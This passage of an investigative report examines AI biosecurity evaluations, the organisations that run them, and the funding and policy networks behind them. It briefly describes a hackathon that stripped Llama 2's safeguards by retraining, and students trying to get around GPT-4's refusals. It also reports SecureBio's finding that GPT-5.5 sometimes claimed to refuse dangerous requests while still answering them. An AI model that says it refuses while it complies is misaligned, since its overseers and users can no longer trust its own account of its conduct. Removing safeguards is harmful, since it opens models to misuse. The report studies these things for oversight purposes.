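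Casagrande may well have made officials more worried, and his briefing may have influenced the voluntary commitments that the White House announced with AI companies on 21 July 2023, which gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant risks. The dates fit if the visit was in the spring. But Anthropic was also briefing the government on its findings, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the same danger in Senate testimony in July. There is no good way to separate Casagrande's effect from Anthropic's, especially as both were drawing on the same tests.

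### OpenAI's trial with Gryphon

OpenAI ran the comparison that Anthropic's exercise lacked. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reports a trial with 100 people. Fifty were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were at student level, with at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Gryphon had also helped RAND, a US research organisation, with a similar but smaller study.

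Gryphon's biosecurity specialists wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants answered in writing and did no laboratory work. Their supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median time was about three hours.

A Gryphon specialist with a doctorate in virology marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the marks. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

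Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 higher among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low throughout, and OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. It had tested every measure separately for each task and each group, and with that many tests some large differences will turn up by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by making each test stricter:

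threshold for each test = usual threshold / number of tests

Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make fifty tests. Dividing the conventional threshold of 0.05 by fifty would require each p-value to be below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple tests.

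Each group had so few people that OpenAI could detect only very large differences, so the lack of a statistically significant result is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It also treated a score of 8 out of 10 as particularly concerning, and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though these differences were not significant either.

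The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models. Experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model refused less. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Even the gain in completeness may be partly due to chatbots' tendency to write long answers.

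Other features of the trial probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it could have been. OpenAI switched off tools such as web browsing for security reasons. Participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas real attackers could work in a team for months. But OpenAI measured only access to information, and people who write a better plan may still fail in the laboratory.

OpenAI's most useful finding may have been that the internet held more dangerous material than the company had expected. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism had nevertheless been rare, and concluded that access to laboratories and expertise in fields such as virology were more likely to be the bottleneck. This conclusion counted against the trial's threat model, in which attackers mainly lack information, and agreed with what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had said two months earlier. It is also some evidence against the suspicion that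 Gryphon was hired to produce frightening results.

But OpenAI wrote that the results showed "a clear and urgent need for more work", partly because future models might be much more helpful. It also argued that ordinary statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could do far more harm. This is a reasonable view for a company deciding how careful to be, but OpenAI had no agreed standard for how large a difference would be dangerous, so almost any result would have supported more testing. Casagrande, whose firm sold such testing, was a co-author.

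The trial tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, several generations behind the models released in 2026, so its evidence about danger is now mainly of historical interest.

### From Gryphon to Deloitte

Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets. *Deloitte Buys Gryphon Scientific in Biosecurity and Public Health Capability Expansion Push* (Edwards, 2024) reports that the price was undisclosed. Deloitte wanted the firm's experience with AI as well as its skills in laboratory safety, disease outbreaks and emergency planning. Deloitte's federal health practice took a leading part in the announcement and expected to offer Gryphon's expertise to government agencies.

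Gryphon Scientific had already tried to win federal work on AI in 2023, when it advertised for partners in a presentation for BENGAL, a programme on language model threats at the US intelligence community's research agency. It offered its experience of testing popular models and said it had developed tools for both government bodies and companies that build language models.

Gryphon's business has stayed in AI testing under its new owner, Deloitte. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview included long virology tasks that Deloitte had developed with SecureBio and another contractor, Signature Science. Because the former federal contractor was by then writing tests with SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy has funded, their work can no longer serve as independent checks on each other.

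Gryphon's history still counts against a strong version of the network explanation. The firm had built its expertise largely through government work, and Anthropic and OpenAI hired it for their own safety programmes. Open Philanthropy was one of several clients, though its $2 million grant was larger than the contract for the gain-of-function study. Without that funding, Gryphon would still have had much of the expertise Anthropic needed. But the firm's history can't explain why Anthropic chose biology for its trial of this kind of red-teaming. The network could have influenced that choice through the beliefs of people at Anthropic, without funding Gryphon.

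There were also social ties. At a Brookings event in April 2025, Casagrande, by then a managing director at Deloitte, shared a panel with specialists from NTI and RAND, both Open Philanthropy grantees. Well into the discussion of AI and biosafety, the moderator joked that he could not get the three of them to disagree about anything. A sceptic like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have disagreed with them.

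Casagrande also proposed on that panel that the US government buy only from AI companies that prove their models are relatively safe. He argued that careful companies currently bear costs that careless competitors avoid. Such a rule would also increase demand for the testing that Deloitte sells, so Deloitte has a financial interest in the subject even without philanthropic funding.

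## SecureBio, its virology tests and who pays for them

SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is much closer to the network than Gryphon was. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, co-founded it, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio*, and Open Philanthropy has given it a series of grants. One of its two divisions looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. The other writes tests for AI models, and several leading developers use these tests.

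### More people able to cause a pandemic

Esvelt's main worry did not start with chatbots. In 2022 he published a paper on preparing for "a future in which thousands can release new pandemics". Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and while few people have the skills to do it, there may be nobody in both groups. As more people gain the skills, that becomes less likely:

expected attempts = people able to cause a pandemic × share of them who would try

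Suppose, for illustration, that one able person in a million would try. The expected number of attempts is then 0.03 with 30,000 able people and 30 with 30 million. The figure of 30,000 comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), who cite in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* an estimate that up to that many researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus.

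AI matters in this argument because it could quickly increase the number of people able to obtain pandemic agents. Soice, Rocha and colleagues predicted in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) that chatbots would make such agents accessible "even to people with little or no laboratory training" once scientists had credibly identified them. They conceded that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, but attributed this mainly to how little is publicly known about which agents would work, rather than to the chatbots' limits.

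The formula treats people as either able or unable, which leaves out most of what specialists disagree about. Someone can have all the relevant information and still lack the hands-on skill, the equipment or the patience. The share of able people who would try may also change as their number grows. Years of scientific training probably deter or expose some dangerous people, and a good enough chatbot would remove that filter. But someone who would never finish a microbiology degree may also give up on a long, frustrating laboratory project.

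States matter less in Esvelt's threat model, and a chatbot would add less to their abilities anyway, because they can already hire experts.

### Grants from two programmes

Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology, and filed the grant under biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a much smaller grant of $37,000, made in March 2025, which it filed under risks from advanced AI. These and the other grants on the funder's website are:

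| Sum | Purpose | Could it pay for AI testing? |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 over three years | General support | Yes, in part |
| $3,430,000 | Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's early-warning programme | No |
| $1,420,937 over three years | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology | Possibly |
| $340,000 | An earlier project on pathogen early warning | No |
| $37,000 | Measuring how groups of experts do on a virology test | Yes |
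| $18,550 | Public dashboard of AI models' biology scores | Yes |

The total is about $9.2 million, close to the $9.4 million listed on Longterm Wiki. The two grants specifically for AI testing make up only 0.6% of the $9.2 million, although general support can also pay the salaries of people who write tests.

The $37,000 grant came from Open Philanthropy's AI programme and paid SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to make one of its tests of AI models easier to interpret. SecureBio had compared the models with virologists working alone. The new study would compare them with experts working together, as scientists often do, which would be fairer and could make the models look less impressive.

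### Two exercises in 2023

Before SecureBio had a proper test, its staff took part in two chatbot exercises that policy papers later cited. Soice and colleagues describe the first, which took place on an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, to find out how much the chatbots would help someone trying to cause a pandemic. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices.

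At the end of the hour the groups reported their findings, which formed the basis of the paper. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risks on the course, so they may have known better than most people what to ask. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits and called the work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments.

Gopal and colleagues ran the second exercise, a hackathon with 17 people who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. It used Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters and anyone could run or modify it. Participants put the same openly malicious requests to two versions of the model. Meta's own version almost always refused, while a version that outside developers had retrained to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to answer.

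Gopal and colleagues made the requests openly malicious so that Meta's version would refuse them all. It could then stand in for a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, while the retrained version showed what users would get if the developer released that model's weights and somebody removed the safeguards. Retraining cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original. Gopal and colleagues concluded that good safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, and proposed making developers legally liable for very large harms.

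Only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instructions about openly malicious requests. In the one to three hours available, nobody produced a plan that the team judged completely feasible, although one person came close. Where participants had missed something important, the team asked the retrained model about it and found that it could answer. But the team already knew what to ask, unlike the non-experts in the threat model.

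Neither exercise had a control group that used only the internet. The classroom exercise had no comparison group at all. The hackathon compared one chatbot with another, which could show the effect of removing the safeguards but not whether either chatbot was more useful than a search engine.

Critics of the hackathon made this objection soon after the paper came out. They pointed out that the relevant information was already in journals and textbooks, and that someone who could follow it in a laboratory might not need a chatbot. They also thought the hard part was practical skill, which neither exercise tested. One critic asked why anyone would run a small experiment on current models if the real claim was about much better ones.

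Members of the hackathon team accepted much of this. One wrote that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had considered including one but decided against it. They agreed that the study did not show that existing open-weight models increased the risk from non-experts. Their concern was future models, which they expected to make fewer mistakes and to work like a cheap expert tutor, explaining results and suggesting what to try next. They also argued that a few hours with such a model might persuade a malicious person that biology was worth attempting.

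This reply is reasonable as a forecast, but it means the experiment adds little to the argument. Success by the participants would have supported the warning, and when they failed, the authors still issued it, arguing that later models would do better. It is hard to think of a result that would have reassured them. One member of the team defended the exercise partly on the ground that it made the point clearer to people in policy. In that respect it resembled Rocco Casagrande's box of test tubes at the White House.

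Both papers recommended work that people in Esvelt's circle were already doing or would soon take up. Soice and colleagues wanted specialists in catastrophic biological risks to evaluate every model larger than GPT-3 before release, and SecureBio now sells or donates that service to AI companies. Soice and colleagues also wanted every company that makes synthetic DNA to screen its orders, which is the purpose of SecureDNA, another organisation that Esvelt co-founded. People tend to work on what they think is important, so this overlap isn't sinister, but it means that the same group described the problem, produced the early evidence for it and offered the solution.

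### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's next major contribution, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), was much more careful. SecureBio published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The test is meant to measure the tacit knowledge that virologists usually pick up from colleagues. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

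SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built the test. They recruited virologists partly by approaching people at a virology conference. The recruits had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because contributors were counted differently.

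Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither they nor the writers knew who the others were. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with access to web search and threw out any they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The team concentrated on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

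The check against web search partly fixes what was wrong with the 2023 exercises, because a model is less likely to score well only by repeating what anyone could quickly look up. But it compares a model with a search engine one question at a time, and nobody has to finish a piece of work.

To find out how people do, SecureBio gave virologists questions chosen to match their own declared specialities. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, but since each virologist saw only some of the questions, those two figures are not a like-for-like comparison. The better measure is the share of experts that a model beat on the same questions the expert had answered:

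| Model | Score on VCT | Share of experts it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |

According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before the test was published. The 2026 scores come from SecureBio's own pre-release evaluations. SecureBio reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert who took the test, and GPT-5.5 the second. The GPT-5.6 Sol score, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

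Progress on the test seems to have slowed, with a gain of about ten percentage points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The slowdown may reflect the limits of the test as much as those of the models. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and once models outperform the people who wrote the answers, it is hard to tell whether the model or the expert is wrong.

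In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times. The best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and those released by April 2025. This makes it unlikely that SecureBio had simply picked a few flattering results. However, Justen also co-wrote the hackathon paper, so his study is not fully independent of SecureBio.

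### How developers came to use it

SecureBio wanted companies to build its tests into their policies. Its *AI and Biotechnology Risks* says good measurements "can feed directly into model developers' responsible scaling policies", which set out what companies will do when a model becomes dangerous. This largely happened, and by November 2025 four leading developers were using its tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists a virology troubleshooting test with images and a separate external evaluation by SecureBio.

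Two people from SecureBio also helped write *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a standard for how companies should report chemical and biological benchmark results. Researchers later used the standard to grade developers' model reports. Four of the other six authors came from METR and from GovAI, which studies AI governance, a sign of how closely biosecurity and AI safety people were working together by then. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits.

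Anthropic's work with Gryphon began in early 2023, before either of the papers from Esvelt's group, so SecureBio's published studies did not lead Anthropic to start testing for biological risk. SecureBio's influence came later and was mainly over what companies measured. Without VCT, companies would probably have used other biology questions, as Gryphon had already shown they could. But another test might have put more weight on textbook knowledge, and companies might not have had the claim that models outperform expert virologists when they were deciding on safeguards.

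### Why a high score does not show uplift

A VCT score measures how often a model agrees with what a few virologists considered the right answer. SecureBio thinks this explains the experts' poor results, since a single virologist often misses the consensus. A model trained on papers, patents and online discussions may have absorbed something close to that consensus. This ability would probably be useful to a scientist with a failed experiment, but it is several steps away from helping somebody cause harm.

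A novice first has to get far enough to have a specific problem, notice it and describe it correctly. In VCT, experts have already done this by writing the descriptions and choosing the pictures. SecureBio partly accepts the point, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can help people reach the point where they get stuck. This may be true, but VCT does not test it.

The user then has to recognise good advice and act on it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol gets nearly half the questions wrong by VCT's marking. An experienced scientist can often spot bad advice or try something else, but a beginner may spend weeks following it. Human experts score even worse on the test, but that matters less here because in practice they can usually see the laboratory and don't rely on a single answer.

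Advice on ordinary virology is also different from help with a weapon. SecureBio says that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because all its techniques are standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research. NTI set up a working group of biology evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with technical advice from SecureBio. According to its overview (NTI, 2026), none of the evaluations it covers directly measures biological risk.

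SecureBio asked some of the virologists who helped build VCT whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. It then asked whether they used such models in their work, and all said no. Perhaps they hadn't caught up with the technology, which had improved very quickly. But their expectations are weak evidence of uplift, because they hadn't used the models in their own work.

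A high score still removes one reason to think the models harmless, but it doesn't show whether people do better with their help, which researchers later tried to measure in a laboratory trial. SecureBio has been moving in the same direction. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that its AI team tripled in size in 2025 and concentrated on tools that test more than "does the model know biology".

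The newer evaluations also focus more on people who already have some expertise. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They thought the model's tendency to withhold practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people. They judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift", although it still needed human judgement. These are expert impressions, again without a control group. They also do not quite fit Esvelt's original argument, because better tools for existing experts do not much enlarge the pool of able people.

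### Testing paid for by the companies tested

SecureBio began with grants from philanthropists, but AI companies now pay for part of its work. SecureBio staff say that when its AI team evaluates a company's model, the company typically covers the cost. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.5. According to its published principles, though, SecureBio asks for funding in some engagements with companies and declines it in others.

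In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its detection work, nearly twice the total of all the Open Philanthropy grants listed above. SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio staff say the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial arm and that the two have almost identical boards.

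SecureBio might go easy on OpenAI to protect its income, a danger its staff do not dismiss. They worry less about an explicit demand than about gradually becoming more generous without being asked. They also see access to models as a stronger incentive than the grant, because companies choose who tests their models before release, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week. An evaluator who annoys a company might get less time or no access.

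But money from AI companies could also bias an evaluator in the other direction. SecureBio's AI team has a reason to exist only while people consider biological misuse a serious risk, so it has an interest in finding enough danger to justify more tests. Critics of the network tend to worry that evaluators exaggerate, while critics of AI companies tend to worry that they are too lenient. A paid evaluator could do both by stressing how capable a model is while praising its safeguards, and companies might be comfortable with that.

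SecureBio says it has several protections against these pressures:

- It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and says that it discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report.
- It publishes its own reports, which companies see in advance. They may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.
- It keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, to check whether a model has seen the test before.
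- Its AI and detection teams have separate leaders and budgets. The foundation's grant can pay only for detection, and it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish.

The best evidence that these rules work comes from April 2026, when SecureBio's AI team evaluated GPT-5.5. SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months and did not yet have an answer. The team's leaders knew about the discussions but still published the damaging finding that the model sometimes said it was refusing a dangerous request and then gave a partial or even complete answer. In one set of tasks, it said every time that it was refusing but still earned points for its answers.

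That counts in SecureBio's favour, though it is only one case. The report's opening summary calls the model's refusals "relatively robust", and only later sections show how empty some of them were. The summary could be a fair overall judgement, because the scientists who questioned the model by hand did find it cautious. But the drift that staff worry about would look roughly the same, and an outsider can't tell which it is. SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol was blunter about safeguards, saying that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

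Apollo Research, which tests AI models for other dangers, has stricter rules. It asks companies to pay a fair market price for its evaluations but refuses any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. If the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI count as one organisation, SecureBio's grant would break that rule. SecureBio separates its two teams for the same purpose, but this depends on staff in one team not caring whether their colleagues get funded.

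SecureBio staff estimate that if they had turned down OpenAI-linked funding, their detection work would have fallen about six months behind. If they had also refused donations from Coefficient Giving and from people connected with other AI companies, mainly Anthropic employees, they think it would have been extremely hard to raise enough, and they would have had to shrink the work considerably or change it to suit other funders. So few people fund this kind of biosecurity that an organisation in the field can hardly avoid donors with a stake in AI.

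Government contracts may reduce SecureBio's dependence on its existing funders. In February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio had previously won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European group also includes GovAI, so this new source of money is funding several familiar organisations.

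### OpenAI as a funder of biosecurity

OpenAI now funds biosecurity work beyond SecureBio. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that the company chose NTI and 13 other organisations for grants from more than 400 applicants. NTI will study how to share information about biological risks from AI across borders and between laboratories. The 14 grants total $1 million, and each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. NTI's share of the grant money is not public, but it must be small compared with the roughly $25 million that NTI received from Open Philanthropy.

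The OpenAI Foundation is a much larger funder. According to Granted AI, a site about grant funding, it has pledged $1 billion for 2026 and made preventing biological threats one of its priorities. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants, to lead its work on life sciences and curing diseases. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its programme on resilience to AI risks and was involved in the discussions with SecureBio. Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Strategic Investments in Biodefense* that OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in November 2025 in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that aims to reduce biological risks made worse by AI.

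Some of this is money a worried company ought to spend. Early warning would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and it doesn't rely on any developer's safeguards. SecureBio staff still see two risks in the foundation's grant. OpenAI might feel freer to release dangerous models if it believes defences are improving, or it might point to the grant when critics ask for costlier precautions. They think the first effect is small compared with the commercial, legal and reputational pressures on the company. The second is their greatest concern about the grant.

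OpenAI's money arrived too late to explain why biology became a priority in AI testing. OpenAI had been running biology trials since 2023. It first treated a model as High risk in biology in July 2025, before its investment in Red Queen Bio and more than a year before its grant to SecureBio. From 2026, though, industry money could help keep biology a high priority even if philanthropists lost interest.

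## RAND, the Horizon fellows and the 2023 executive order

Gryphon and SecureBio could offer tests to AI companies, but only a government could require all of them to report results. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their safety testing. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests the companies had run on four subjects. The first was whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire and use biological weapons.

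Staff at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government on national security, helped shape the 2023 order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND millions of dollars that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was also funding technology specialists in Senate offices through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico described many of these connections in an October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

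### The gifts to RAND

Published figures for the RAND grants differ because they count different gifts. Politico reported $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. In a letter of September 2024, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz gave a figure of $16 million for AI alone. The difference comes mostly from a third gift, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. With later gifts, including one listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, the record looks like this:

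| Date | Sum | Programme | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | AI | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity | Policy and technical research, and bringing people into the field |
| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | AI | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5,000,000 | AI | Emerging technology initiatives |
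| 2024 | $2,500,000 | AI | Emerging technology fellowships and research |
| No date listed | $6,000,000 | AI | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | AI | Much the same as October 2023 |

Cruz's figure of $16 million is the sum of the April and October 2023 gifts. It excludes the biosecurity gift, which is the largest of the seven and the most relevant to biology. Open Philanthropy lists that gift at $14 million, $4 million more than Politico reported, perhaps because it added money later, as it did with its 2019 award to the Johns Hopkins center. The seven gifts total $46 million, nearly as much as the Johns Hopkins center received over a longer period.

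RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all of this money at his discretion, so Open Philanthropy formally had no say over particular studies. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes".

However, a funder has less need to direct a recipient whose views it already knows. Open Philanthropy said Matheny's work had impressed it in the White House, at the intelligence community's research agency and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny was CSET's founding director, and Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of it, with $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021.

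Matheny was also speaking publicly about these risks before the RAND gifts began. He testified to a Senate committee a month before the first gift (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In a presentation to the House intelligence committee, published by RAND, he named synthetic biology and AI as two significant threats to national security. The gifts therefore don't explain why RAND's leader cared about AI and biology, though they probably explain part of RAND's capacity to work on them, since they paid for researchers, training and a fund that he controlled.

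### Outside salaries in government offices

Horizon places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders started the fellowship while they were consultants to Open Philanthropy and later set up their own organisation. Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

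By October 2023, three senators leading on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and a spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focusing on Young's role in a national commission on biotechnology. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had recently proposed licensing companies that build advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for congressional committees.

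The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency, which gives an office an extra specialist at little or no cost. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

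Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices in Congress. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

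A planning document from August 2022 complicates these replies. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. This preference for shared views is weaker than the one in its scholarships for biosecurity careers. The placements also look politically mixed. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

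Stretton's objection doesn't depend on what the fellows believe, though. An office with a biosecurity specialist will hear about biosecurity sooner and take it more seriously than an office without one. But there is no evidence that this affected the rules on AI and biology. Politico did not connect any Horizon fellow with a particular biology provision, several offices said that fellows worked under senior staff, and Executive Order 14110 came from the White House, not Congress. Horizon may matter more over time, because many fellows get permanent government jobs afterwards.

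Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, had earlier used the same law to bring Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to the White House to help develop the administration's AI policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described the hire, based on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy covered his salary.

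Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He is best known for helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The records are good evidence that a few people moved between Open Philanthropy's grantees and senior government posts. They offer very little evidence about biology, and they stop before RAND received its gifts and before ChatGPT came out.

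### What RAND contributed to the order

Accounts of RAND's role differ. Cruz's letter cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, the part of the order on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week.

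Cruz, probably referring to that remark, wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" helping to draft the order. That overstates the remark, which was about informing the policy rather than drafting it and was made at a meeting inside RAND. Neither side disputes that RAND sent the White House proposals and that some of them were useful.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who reportedly helped to write the drafts, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the proposal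 was not yet final.

The best public record of what Alstott wanted is his Senate testimony of 19 September 2023. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) said existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. He expected the barriers to keep falling until one person acting alone could kill millions, especially as gene synthesis machines became cheaper and more common. Kevin Esvelt at SecureBio has much the same threat model. Alstott cited no study for the claim about existing models, and gave the testimony as his own opinion, not as RAND research.

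According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), the other witnesses were Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre in Washington, and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding the employers of two of the three witnesses. Senator Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that what he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

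### Did the order contain all six recommendations?

Alstott ended his testimony with six recommendations, and Cruz wrote a year later that the executive order "captures all six". The text of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), only partly supports him. The comparison below covers Section 4, where RAND was reportedly most involved:

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
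|---|---|
| Large computing clusters should be reported and secured, and their operators should check who uses them | Reporting required; identity checks planned for some foreign customers; no security standard for clusters |
| Security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold, but companies only report what security they have |
| Independent assessment of these models, with unsafe ones held back | Companies report their own test results; no power to stop a release |
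| A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Identity checks on customers who buy synthetic genetic material or the machines that make it | Customer screening included in a framework that sellers are encouraged to adopt |
| Compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Screening standards, enforced through conditions on federal research money |

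Five of the six subjects appear in Section 4, most in a weaker form. The closest match is the threshold of 10^26 computing operations used to train a model. Round numbers like this are partly arbitrary, so its appearance in both the September testimony and the October order means that either RAND supplied it or both took it from the same source.

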